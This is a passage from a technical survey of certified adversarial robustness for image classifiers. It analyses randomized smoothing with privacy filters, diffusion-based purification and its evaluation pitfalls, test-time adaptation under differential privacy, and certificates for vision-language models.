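The deployed system returns A in all of the same runs, and perhaps in some that spend more. Its share of A is therefore at least as large, and A keeps its majority up to the radius

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_s)}{\sqrt{s}},$$

provided that $p_s$ is above one half.

If 98% of the runs pick $\sigma = 1$ and 95% of those return A, then $p_2 = 0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$. With $s = 2$, the radius is about 1.05, more than two and a half times the 0.40 from the filter that allows $s = 17$. The calculation treats the other 2% of runs as if they had all returned the wrong label, but this reduces the radius much less than lowering $s$ increases it.

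The limit $s$ can differ between images without invalidating the certificate, because it is used only to calculate the radius and does not affect how the deployed system classifies images. By contrast, choosing a noise level separately for each image changes the classifier itself.

One batch of runs gives a count for each of the limits 2, 5 and 17, but picking the largest radius afterwards is valid only if all three confidence bounds hold together. Dividing the failure probability by three ensures this. With 100,000 runs, this correction lowers the radius in this example by about 0.001. The certifier can avoid the correction by choosing $s$ from the small first batch that also selects the candidate label.

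Certifying the choice of noise level first, as Sun and colleagues do, gives a still larger radius here. If 98% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 1$ vote for noise level 1, that choice has a certified radius of 2.05. If the label then gets 95% of a separate vote at $\sigma = 1$, its radius is 1.64. The system returns the smaller radius, 1.64. The two radii do not have to share a budget because the first vote fixes the noise level for the whole second vote.

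The table compares the three methods on images where the runs pick different levels. In every case, 95% of the votes at each level are for the correct label.

| Second noise level picked | Filter that allows 17 | Best limit s | Choice certified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 98% of runs, lower in the rest | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 in 98% of runs, 1 in the rest | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 in 98% of runs, 1 in the rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
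| 0.5 in half of runs, 1 in the other half | 0.40 | 0.74 | none |

The first look matters most when the second is equally noisy, since it then accounts for half of the budget used. When the second look uses 16, the first look's 1 hardly changes the radius. In the last row, neither noise level has a majority, so certifying the choice first gives no radius. Counting runs still gives one, because the runs only have to agree on the label, not on the noise level.

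Equal vote shares are somewhat unfair to the system with two looks, because its final classifier can use both noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, a 95% share at $\sigma = 1$ means that the boundary is 1.64 away. Averaging the two copies reduces the noise to 0.71 and raises the share to 99%. Even if no run has both a wrong output and a high privacy loss, $p_2$ is then 0.97 and the radius is 1.33, which is closer to 1.64 but still below it.

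### Why an odometer reading is not yet a radius

Lyu and colleagues propose odometers as a way to certify defences that, like that of Alfarra and colleagues, adapt their noise freely and have no natural total budget. But an odometer reading limits the privacy loss in one run, while a certificate concerns the label's share over all runs. Readings can vary widely between runs on the same image, and an attack can make high readings more common.

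It is possible to combine the readings from many runs. Let $\tau$ be the reading at the end of a run, for an attack of length $r$. If the reading is correct, the run's outputs are at most $e^\tau$ times as probable on the attacked image as on the original. The share of votes that go to labels other than A on the attacked image is then at most

$$\delta+\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{label}\ne\text{A}\}\big],$$

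where the average is over runs on the original image, $\delta$ is the odometer's failure probability, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong vote and 0 otherwise. If the result is below one half, A keeps its majority against attacks of that length.

This bound is loose even in the simplest case. For a single noisy copy at a fixed noise level $\sigma$ and a label with 95% of the votes, it gives a radius of at most about $1.24\sigma$, compared with the standard $1.64\sigma$, and reaching $1.24\sigma$ requires a $\delta$ of about 0.25. The odometer's extra factor hardly matters in privacy work, where $\delta$ is usually tiny, but with a $\delta$ this large it would reduce the radius further.

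Sampling is a more serious problem because it can miss rare wrong votes with high readings. A wrong vote with a reading of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reading of zero. If such votes occur once in 100,000 runs, they add 0.22 to the bound, but a batch of 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The certifier therefore needs a proven upper limit on the reading, and a system that enforces such a limit is using a filter.

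Counting only the runs that spend at most $s$ avoids both problems. This method needs no limit on the deployed system's total spending, because it treats every run that exceeds $s$ as lost, and it keeps the tight Gaussian formula for the rest. It therefore serves much of the purpose of an odometer, but it gives no radius for an image on which most runs exceed $s$.

The published system closest to Lyu and colleagues' proposal uses a filter. In 2025, Shpilevskiy and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, built a Gaussian filter into a diffusion model. It is unclear whether anyone has built a certified defence around an odometer.

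## Diffusion denoising that looks at the input again at each step

Shpilevskiy and colleagues built Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing around a Gaussian filter. The system starts from pure noise and turns it into a picture of the input over 20 steps, using the raw input again at many of them. Most other diffusion defences use the input only once, at the start, and some of those get the standard certificate without having to track a budget.

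### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to recover images from noise. During training it receives mixtures of an image $x$ and standard Gaussian noise $z$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z,$$

and learns to predict $x$. (Most networks predict $z$, which amounts to the same thing.) The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the image at full strength plus noise with standard deviation

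$$\tau_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

so every step corresponds to a noise level. For example, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$ corresponds to a level of 0.5, and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ to a level of 1.

To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each one it predicts the finished image, takes a weighted average of this prediction and the current state, and adds a little fresh noise. The prediction gets sharper as the noise level falls.

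### Noise added once

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a public diffusion model. Their system adds noise of level $\sigma$ to the image, finds the diffusion step with $\tau_t = \sigma$, and classifies the model's prediction at that step. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so a vote over many noisy copies has the standard certified radius. On ImageNet, the system certified 71.1% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 33.0% for the earlier denoiser, although part of the gain comes from a much stronger classifier.

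Carlini and colleagues use a single prediction instead of running all the remaining steps. Each further step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original. At $\sigma = 1$, the full process produced sharper pictures than the single prediction but added details that were not in the original, which caused classification errors. The fresh noise seems to cause the problem, rather than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, a sampler that adds no noise between steps raised the accuracy of one classifier from 35.8% to 53.8% and of a stronger one from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

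In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the fresh noise and voted over the results. They show that an ideal reverse process draws each possible image with a probability proportional to how common the image is in the data times how well it fits the noisy copy. One draw may be an image of the wrong class, so they run the process 40 times from the same noisy copy, with ten steps each, and take the most frequent label. That label counts as one vote in the usual certification.

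The inner vote uses only the noisy copy, so it is also post-processing, but it can greatly increase the radius. Suppose 90% of the reverse runs give the right label for every noisy copy. With one run per copy, the label gets 90% of the votes and a radius of $1.28\sigma$. With an inner vote over five runs, at least three are right with probability 99.1%, and the radius is $2.38\sigma$. The gain is smaller if the errors come from the noisy copies themselves, because repeating the reverse process cannot correct those errors.

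Xiao and colleagues report certifying 67.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 and 42.2% at radius 2.0, compared with 59.8% and 31.0% for the single prediction with the same diffusion model and classifier. Without the inner vote, using more steps lowered certified accuracy. Their method needs 400 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy, so certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes four million passes.

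### Purifiers without a certificate

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, also adds noise once and then runs the reverse process, but it classifies a single purified image. The privacy argument still implies that a label appearing in 99% of runs on the original must appear in at least 91% of runs on any image at an L2 distance of $\sigma$. But a user who gets one run can get a wrong label, and nobody has counted votes over repeated runs to establish the 99%. A majority vote over many runs would have a certificate, but at a noise level of 0.25 its L2 radius would be too small to cover an L∞ limit of 8/255, as with Yoon, Hwang and Lee's purifier.

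Guided purifiers use the raw input at every step. The reverse process can drift away from the input, so they pull each intermediate result back towards it. If the input is an attacked image, this also brings back part of the attack. The later steps are no longer post-processing because each one uses the input again, so a certificate for the first addition of noise does not cover them. Shpilevskiy and colleagues list three such defences and note that none has a provable guarantee.

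Experiments on purifiers are unusually easy to get wrong. An exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and the stored intermediate results can exceed a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains that this method is exact in theory but depends in practice on the numerical solver, and *NADD* (2026) warns that the method can overstate robust accuracy. *NADD* also points out that in the original tests of GDMP, a guided purifier, the attacker had no access to the diffusion model's gradients, which is unrealistic for a white-box attack.

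Robust accuracy is much lower under stronger attacks. When *FlowPure* (2025) gave the attacker gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper concludes that none of the purifiers it tested, including its own, is viable against such an attacker.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much an attack's gradients matter. A diffusion purifier kept 69% accuracy under an attack at 8/255 that took its gradients from a substitute network. When the attack instead differentiated through an entire purifier with only nine steps, average accuracy fell to 28.1% in the second half of the attack, with a minimum of 21.9%. The nine-step purifier was a weaker defence, so the better gradient does not explain the entire drop. The full-gradient attack took two days on two high-end graphics cards. *Memory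 Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so the memory needed for exact gradients does not grow with the number of steps. More of the older results will probably be overturned as such tools spread.

### A price for each look

Shpilevskiy and colleagues keep the guidance but charge each use of the input to a budget. Their process starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the input at all. At step $t$ the diffusion model predicts a finished image $\hat x$ from the current state $x_t$. The system moves this prediction towards the input $x$ by a fraction $s$, called the guidance scale, and computes the next state as

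$$x_{t-1}=a_t\big((1-s)\hat x+s\,x\big)+b_t\,x_t+\text{noise},\qquad a_t=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(1-\alpha_t)}{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $b_t$ is a similar constant. With $s = 0$ this is an ordinary reverse step.

The input enters only through the term $a_t s\,x$. If an attacker changes pixel value $i$ by $e_i$, then for a given $x_t$ the centre of the noise at that pixel moves by exactly $a_t s\,e_i$. So the sensitivity is known, although the diffusion model itself is a huge network that nobody could analyse. Per unit of change, the step uses

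$$\frac{s^2a_t^2}{\sigma_{t,i}^2}$$

of that pixel's budget, where $\sigma_{t,i}$ is the standard deviation of the noise on pixel $i$.

The diffusion model computes $\sigma_{t,i}$ for each pixel from the current state. The budgets therefore depend on earlier outputs, so the fixed-budget theorem does not apply and the system needs a filter. Each pixel starts with a budget of $1/\sigma^2$, and the filter subtracts the amount each step uses. If the remaining budget is too small for a full step, the system lowers $s$ until the step uses exactly what is left. Guidance then stops, and the process continues without the input.

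The certificate then follows directly from the filter theorem. Take an original $x$ and an attacked image $x+e$, where $e$ has an L2 length of at most $r$, and suppose that a run has reached some state $x_t$. The next state is Gaussian for both inputs, with the same noise, because the model computes the noise from $x_t$ alone. The squared budget of the step is the sum over pixels of $(s\,a_te_i/\sigma_{t,i})^2$. Adding up all the steps and grouping the terms by pixel gives

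$$\sum_i e_i^2\sum_t\frac{s_{t,i}^2a_t^2}{\sigma_{t,i}^2}\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma^2}\;\le\;\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the guidance scale actually used for that pixel at that step. The first inequality is what the filter enforces, and it holds on every run for every input. The whole run is therefore $r/\sigma$-GDP. The unguided steps and the classifier are post-processing, and a majority vote over full runs gets the standard radius for noise level $\sigma$.

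The published proof is longer but reaches the same result. It first considers attacks on a single pixel, then combines the pixels using a theorem about private mechanisms that run in parallel.

### Detail against fidelity

With $s = 1$, the guided stage is a slow way of making an ordinary noisy copy. To see this, suppose that each step adds the standard amount of noise for a reverse process. (The following calculation is not in the paper but follows from its formulas.) A step that lowers the noise level from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ then uses

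$$s^2\Big(\frac{1}{\tau'^2}-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

of the budget. When the steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so guidance from pure noise down to level $\tau$ costs $s^2/\tau^2$ in total. With $s = 1$ the budget of $1/\sigma^2$ runs out at $\tau = \sigma$, and the state has the same distribution as the noisy copy that Carlini and colleagues make in one go.

With $s = 0.8$, the value that Shpilevskiy and colleagues used at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.5, the budget runs out when the noise level reaches $0.8\sigma$. The diffusion model then works on a picture with less noise than a single noisy copy at level $\sigma$, but only 80% of the picture's signal comes from the input. The other 20% comes from the model's own earlier predictions. The ratio of input signal to noise is therefore the same as in the single copy. The real process differs somewhat from these figures because the diffusion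 model sets its own noise.

So guidance gives the model no extra information about the input, and uses some of the model's guesses to fill in detail. Correct guesses make the result easier to classify, but wrong ones may change what the picture shows, as in Shpilevskiy and colleagues' example of a blurry dog that becomes a detailed cat. Any gain over static smoothing has to come from making better use of one noisy copy, as Smith and Thakurta's construction also implies.

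The trade should matter more at high noise. Shpilevskiy and colleagues argue that at $\sigma = 1$ a single prediction is already clear enough in most cases, so there is little detail to gain.

### Results on 250 photographs

Shpilevskiy and colleagues presented the method at a 2025 workshop, with tests on 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. They reran the two static methods with the same diffusion model and classifier. In the table, "certified" is certified accuracy at radius 0, the percentage of images for which the correct label had a proven lead. "Plain" is the percentage for which the correct label got the most votes, whether or not its lead was proven.

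| Method | σ = 1.0, certified | σ = 1.5, certified | σ = 2.0, certified | σ = 1.0, plain | σ = 1.5, plain | σ = 2.0, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 | 69.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| DensePure, 1 run per copy | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 46.4 |
| DensePure, 5 runs per copy | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 45.2 |
| Adaptive, 1 run | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 | 68.8 | 58.0 | 47.6 |
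| Adaptive, 5 runs after guidance | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 |
| Adaptive, single prediction after guidance | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |

Each image accounts for 0.4 percentage points. With five runs, the adaptive method certifies three fewer images than DensePure at $\sigma = 1$, three more at 1.5 and two more at 2.0. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Even if the two methods disagreed on only three images, chance alone would favour the same method on all three a quarter of the time.

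The comparison with Carlini and colleagues is more informative. At $\sigma = 1$, their method leads the five-run adaptive version by four images, which is again too few to matter. It trails by 21 images at $\sigma = 1.5$, which is hard to attribute to chance, and by 13 at $\sigma = 2.0$, which is probably a real difference but less certain. DensePure with five runs leads their method by nearly as much at those two settings, 18 and 11 images, so most of the adaptive version's gain does not need guidance.

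The version in the table's last row gives the best evidence that guidance itself helps. It stops as soon as the budget runs out and takes a single prediction, so it differs from Carlini and colleagues' method only in how it reaches the noisy state. It certifies 16 more images at $\sigma = 1.5$ and 11 more at 2.0, and correctly labels 12 more at 1.5. It also doesn't need repeated runs.

However, Shpilevskiy and colleagues apparently tuned the guidance scale and the number of steps at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.5 on the test images, since they describe all their experiments as using the same 250 images. That would favour the adaptive method at those noise levels. They also ran DensePure with five runs per copy, while Xiao and colleagues used 40, so DensePure might be ahead with 40 runs. The one-run adaptive method's lead over the method of Carlini and colleagues also shrinks at radii above zero.

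In the table, increasing the inner vote from one run to five raised the adaptive method's certified accuracy by 15 images at $\sigma = 1.5$ but lowered its plain accuracy by two. An inner vote strengthens whichever label is ahead for a given noisy copy. With two labels and five runs, a label that appears in 60% of runs gets 68% of the inner votes. Easy images therefore gain certificates, while a few difficult ones switch to a wrong label. The same reasoning explains why the version without unguided steps, which only add randomness, has the best plain accuracy at every noise level.

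### The starting budget

The printed algorithm does not quite match the proof. The filter subtracts squared budgets, so each pixel should start with $1/\sigma^2$, but the algorithm starts it with $1/\sigma$. The two are equal at $\sigma = 1$, but each pixel would get 0.667 instead of 0.444 at $\sigma = 1.5$, and 0.5 instead of 0.25 at $\sigma = 2$. The process would then hide the input only as well as noise of level 1.22 or 1.41, and the claimed radii would be 22% and 41% larger than the proof supports. The gains over Carlini and colleagues occur at $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 2$.

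There appears to be no public code or corrected version that would settle which value the experiments used, but the results suggest it was the right one. DensePure with five runs certifies 61.6% at $\sigma = 1$ and 45.6% at $\sigma = 1.5$, so it should certify roughly 54% at 1.22 and 48% at 1.41. If the adaptive method had used so little noise, its 46.8% and 32.0% would be about 8 and 16 points worse than DensePure at the same true noise level, although the two are almost equal at $\sigma = 1$, where the starting budget is not in doubt. A misprint is the simpler explanation. Either way, an implementation should start from $1/\sigma^2$.

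### What the extra steps cost

Carlini and colleagues' method needs one pass through the diffusion model per noisy copy. The adaptive method with one run needs 20, so certifying an image with 10,000 copies takes 200,000 passes. Five runs take more passes, but they share the guided stage and repeat only the unguided steps. The version that ends with a single prediction needs fewer than 20 passes and has most of the benefit of five runs. All of these need far fewer passes than DensePure's original 400.

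Whether this is worth doing depends on the radius someone needs. The tests cover only noise levels of 1 and above, where at least 38% of images get no certificate even at radius 0. For small radii a lower noise level is better, and Carlini and colleagues' results at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.5 already leave much less room for denoising to improve them.

UBC DSI's *Towards Solving Adversarial Examples with DP-guided Diffusion Models* describes a postdoctoral project at the University of British Columbia to develop the approach. It promises a drastically better balance of accuracy and robustness, and protection against several kinds of attack at once, but reports no results yet. Against L2 attacks, a better balance can only come from better denoising. Against L∞ attacks, a designer could also try to improve the balance by combining guidance with a mask like that of Lyu and colleagues.

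## Running an optimiser on the test input: what a certificate would need

The diffusion system of Shpilevskiy and colleagues uses the input at each step only in a weighted average, so its sensitivity to the input is known exactly. Most defences that optimise at test time compute gradients through a neural network, and it is hard to bound how much these can change with the image. Lyu and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD, the standard method for training networks privately, could help to certify such defences. They name three of the purifiers that Croce and colleagues re-tested: the anti-adversary, the defence of Mao and colleagues, and the defence of Hwang, Lee and Rhee.

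DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes gradient descent in two ways. It computes a separate gradient for each training example and clips it, which means shortening it to length $C$ if it is longer than that limit. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before taking a step. In a defence, the test image would take the place of the training example. A designer could add the noise to the image before the optimiser starts, or follow DP-SGD and add it to every gradient.

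### Noise on the image before the optimiser starts

The first option adds Gaussian noise to the image once and gives the optimiser only the noisy copy, so it doesn't need DP-SGD. The optimiser may then take any number of steps and change the pixels, the weights or a prompt. All of this is post-processing of the noisy copy, so a majority vote has the standard certified radius.

The optimiser must never use the clean image, even as a starting point or to decide when to stop. Many purifiers limit how far the result may move from the input, and here they must measure that distance from the noisy copy. The optimiser must also start from scratch for each noisy copy, with any changed weights reset.

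Running the optimiser afresh on each copy of the input is slow. Mao and colleagues' purifier takes 407 times as long as a plain prediction, so a vote over 10,000 copies takes as long as about 4 million plain predictions. That is about ten minutes per image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues would also have to fix the comparison images in advance instead of taking them from the test batch.

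The optimiser's main task also changes, from removing an attack to making noisy copies easier to classify. The anti-adversary would not help, because it would only reinforce the label that each noisy copy already gets. An optimiser helps only if it corrects labels that the noise has made wrong, as a good denoiser does.

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design. It adapts medical versions of CLIP to noisy images by adjusting the text prompt and leaving the network's weights unchanged. One variant learns the prompt in advance from a few labelled images, so the defence is static and the standard certificate holds. The other learns the prompt from the test image. It makes 100 noisy copies, takes one gradient step to make the average prediction more confident, and uses the resulting prompt for all 10,000 copies in the certification vote.

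The standard proof does not cover this second variant. The 10,000 votes come from a classifier with one particular prompt, but the deployed system would learn a new prompt from an attacked image. The best results use both variants together. They include a lead of 29.6 percentage points over diffusion denoising at radius 1.5 on images of colon tissue. A single small gradient step may well give the clean and attacked images nearly the same prompt, in which case few certificates would be false, but nobody has proved this. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked which attacks the method resists, and Hussein and colleagues replied that the guarantee covers every attack within the radius. None of the three reviewers asked whether the prompt depends on the test image.

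Learning a separate prompt from each noisy copy would make the certificate valid. The alternative is to count the 100 copies against the budget. If they all had the same noise level as the final copy, the total would be 101 times as large and the radius about a tenth as large. Each vote would also need its own 100 copies and its own prompt.

### Noise on every gradient

In the second option, the optimiser uses the clean image at every step, but the system adds noise to each gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that noise added to a computed quantity must match that quantity's sensitivity. A certificate therefore needs a number $L$ such that, for any fixed state of the optimiser, moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Lr$. If the system adds noise of level $s$ to every entry of the gradient, the step is $Lr/s$-GDP and uses $L^2/s^2$ of the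 budget.

The optimiser's result is then already noised, but the classifier still has to look at the image to label it. That look needs its own noise, of level $\sigma_f$. After $T$ steps and the final look, the effective noise level is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_f^2+TL^2/s^2}}.$$

Suppose the designer wants $\sigma = 0.5$, which gives a total budget of 4, and allots half to 40 gradient steps and half to the final look. Each step may use 0.05, so $s$ has to be about $4.5L$, and the final look has noise of 0.71. A single step then uses as much of the budget as an extra noisy copy of the whole image at a noise level of 4.5. If the designer added noise only to the image, the whole budget could go to one copy at 0.5, and any number of steps could be computed from that copy without using more of the budget. Adding noise to the gradients is worthwhile only if the noisy gradients help the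 classifier more than a clearer copy of the image would.

Purifiers are the easier case because the part of their objective that involves a neural network usually depends on the current version of the image. If that version started as a noisy copy, or as pure noise, the gradients of this part use none of the budget. Only the terms that pull the result back towards the original use the clean image. If such a term is half the squared distance between the current image and the original, its gradient is their difference, so $L$ is exactly 1. The guidance in Shpilevskiy and colleagues' system has this form, and the designer of a gradient-based purifier could copy it without analysing the network.

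Defences that adapt the weights can't avoid the problem this way, because the clean image passes through the network whose gradient they need. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The gradient can jump when one of these units switches on, so there may be no finite $L$. With smoother units $L$ is finite, but the provable bounds tend to multiply from layer to layer, and the noise would have to grow with them.

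Smoothing the gradient could supply a usable $L$. If clipping limits every gradient to length $C$, the average gradient over noisy copies at noise level $\sigma_g$ changes by at most about $0.8C/\sigma_g$ per unit of distance, whatever the network. This bound holds for the exact average, but a real system would estimate the average from a limited number of copies. The proof would have to allow for the estimation error, and every vote would need a fresh estimate at every step.

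### What clipping can and cannot certify

DP-SGD does not need $L$. If two gradients each have length at most $C$, they differ by at most $2C$, however far apart the two images are. A step with noise $s$ is therefore $2C/s$-GDP for every pair of images.

Clipping alone cannot certify a useful classifier, because a bound that does not grow with $r$ would have to hold between every pair of images, however different. Suppose a whole classifier were 1-GDP for every pair of images, and "cat" got 90% of the votes on one photograph. "Cat" would then get at least 61% of the votes on every possible image, including all pictures of trucks. So if the system labels even one image "truck" by a majority, no image can give "cat" more than 84% of the votes, and the guarantee certifies nothing.

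What separates cats from trucks is the final look at the image, and the cost of that look does depend on $r$. Combining the two parts gives a valid certificate. The formula below does not come from a published paper, but it follows directly from the composition theorem. If the adaptation steps together are $\mu_a$-GDP for every pair of images, and the final look has noise $\sigma_f$, a label with a share $p$ of the votes has the certified radius

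$$r=\sigma_f\sqrt{\Phi^{-1}(p)^2-\mu_a^2},\qquad \mu_a=\frac{2C\sqrt{T}}{s},$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is larger than $\mu_a$. With $\mu_a = 1$, a label with 99% of the votes gets a radius of $2.10\sigma_f$, compared with $2.33\sigma_f$ without adaptation. At 90% the radius falls from $1.28\sigma_f$ to $0.80\sigma_f$, and below 84% there is no certificate. As before, each vote has to repeat the whole adaptation with fresh noise.

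*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the same two parts to cover changes to both the training data and the test input. It uses DP-SGD in training and Gaussian noise at test time. Counting a fixed privacy loss for any change suits training data, where an attacker may replace a whole record and many records share the noise.

The main practical obstacle is that there is only one test image, so the noise is not shared among many images. With one step and $\mu_a = 1$, the noise on each number in the gradient is $2C$. SS-TPT, the prompt-tuning defence of Kim and Um, adjusts four prompt tokens of 512 numbers each, for a total of 2,048. The noise then has a total length of about $90C$, while the gradient's length is at most $C$. Taking more steps does not help, because each step then needs more noise. For any number of steps,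 the ratio of the total gradient to the total noise is at most $\mu_a/(2\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is now the count of numbers that the optimiser adjusts. If a defence adjusted only ten numbers, the noise would be about six times as long as the gradient, which might leave a usable signal.

SS-TPT would need a noisy input when it scores the altered views, chooses the three most confident ones for the update, and weights the final prediction. In its first step, its optimiser, Adam, moves each number by about the same amount whatever the size of the gradient, so a tiny change to an image can reverse the direction of the move. This is harmless if Adam receives only noised values. The simplest sound version would run the entire method on each noisy copy, which would take about two hours for 10,000 copies at the reported 0.74 seconds each.

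No certified classifier that takes noised gradient steps on its own test input appears to have been published.

### Batches, where other people's images enter

When a system keeps updating a network's weights on batches of test images, as Tent does, the label for one person's image may depend on images that other people submitted. Croce and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker who controls one image in a batch from one who controls them all.

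*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies DP-SGD to five such methods, including Tent. Two of its four authors also worked on Adaptive Randomized Smoothing. For each batch of 64 images, the system clips each image's gradient to length at most $C$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $C\sigma_m$ to the sum, and uses the result to update the scaling parameters of the network's normalisation layers. Replacing one image changes the sum by at most $2C$, so the updates are $2/\sigma_m$-GDP for that image. This guarantee does not weaken as the stream gets longer, because the system uses each image for only one update and everything afterwards is post-processing.

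Li and colleagues removed the filters that several of the original methods use to skip images on which the network is too uncertain, because each filtering decision is based on raw test images. They also excluded networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using the whole batch. In such networks, altering one image would change the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient would no longer limit that image's influence. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could stay, because it does not use the test images.

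Li and colleagues claim privacy, not robustness. Their bound holds however much one image changes. Such a bound was useless for certifying that image's own label, but other users need it because nothing an attacker submits should change their labels. The robustness figures that follow are derived from the paper's privacy guarantee and do not appear in the paper itself. If a label would appear in a share $p$ of runs without the attack, it appears in at least a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-2/\sigma_m)$ of runs after one earlier image is replaced by anything.

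With $\sigma_m = 8.594$, the most private setting in the tests, a label that appears in 99% of runs would still appear in at least 98.2%. The label would keep its majority even if the attacker replaced nine images in one batch, or one image in each of 99 batches, but it would have no protection against an attacker who controls the whole stream, as in the hardest tests of SAFER.

Stronger protection lowers accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, the unadapted network classifies 55.0% of images correctly and ordinary Tent 60.8%. The private version of Tent reaches 62.1% with $\sigma_m = 1.084$, but a label must then win 97% of the runs to be guaranteed to survive the replacement of one image. With $\sigma_m = 8.594$, 59% of the runs is enough, but accuracy is 2.3 percentage points below ordinary Tent.

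The private version can beat the original because clipping itself improves accuracy. Clipping each image's gradient without adding noise raised Tent's accuracy to 64.9%. Clipping only the average gradient of each batch did not help, and it gives no useful bound for a certificate because one image with a huge gradient can still determine the direction of the whole update.

A live system runs the stream only once, so its operator cannot observe the share $p$. The operator could estimate it by keeping 10,000 copies of the model, each with its own noise. Li and colleagues measured 189 milliseconds per batch, so 10,000 copies would take about half an hour per batch, or 30 seconds per image.

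An attack on a user's own image needs separate treatment. In Li and colleagues' algorithm, the system labels each batch before it updates the weights, so a user's image cannot affect the weights that label it. An operator could therefore briefly freeze the weights, add noise to the image and use the ordinary smoothing certificate. If an attacker can alter both the user's image and earlier ones, the certificate has to combine the two budgets, as in the formula for a single image.

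### Altered examples and altered words

Few-shot learning adapts a model to a new task using a handful of labelled examples (support examples). In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify such adaptation against an attacker who may alter up to a stated number of those examples in any way. Their system, LeFCert, measures the distance between the test image's features and those of each support example. For each class, it discards the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest, and combines the result with the image's distance to the text describing the class.

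Discarding the extremes limits the attacker's influence. Suppose five examples of a class are at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Without the largest and smallest, the average is 1.2. An attacker who replaces any one example can only move this average to between 1.1 and 1.3. If the other classes are far enough away, the label cannot change. The proof is deterministic and needs no sampling. The system certifies five test images in under 0.9 seconds.

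Lai and colleagues report that LeFCert certifies 92% of test images on a subset of ImageNet when three support examples are altered, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. But they assume the attacker leaves the test image alone. A change to the test image could alter its distance to every support example at once, so discarding a few extreme distances would not help. A variant called LeFCert-L uses smoothing to limit how far features can move when an image changes slightly, but applies this limit to the support examples.

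Certificates for vision-language models mostly cover changes to the image. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) adds noise to a medical image but leaves the question about it fixed, so its guarantee does not cover changes in the wording. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) certifies CLIP-type classifiers when users write their own prompts. One version stores the features of all the noisy copies of an image, about 205 megabytes per image, to avoid processing the image again for each new prompt. Each certificate applies to one fixed prompt, so the method does not cover a system that chooses its prompt based on the test image.

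Text-generating models raise another difficulty, because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless or the possible commands to a robot, and takes the vote over these classes. Its theory allows the sorter to make mistakes, as long as the error rate has a known bound.

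Gaussian noise doesn't suit attacks that change words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A defence can instead hide words at random. Suppose it masks each word in each copy of the text independently with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces three words. All three are hidden in 72.9% of the copies, and those copies are the same with or without the attack. The attack can therefore shift a label's share of the votes by at most 27.1 percentage points, so a label with more than 77.1% keeps its majority. If the defence hid only half of the words, the same argument could not certify a label against even one replaced word. Inserted and deleted words need a different proof.

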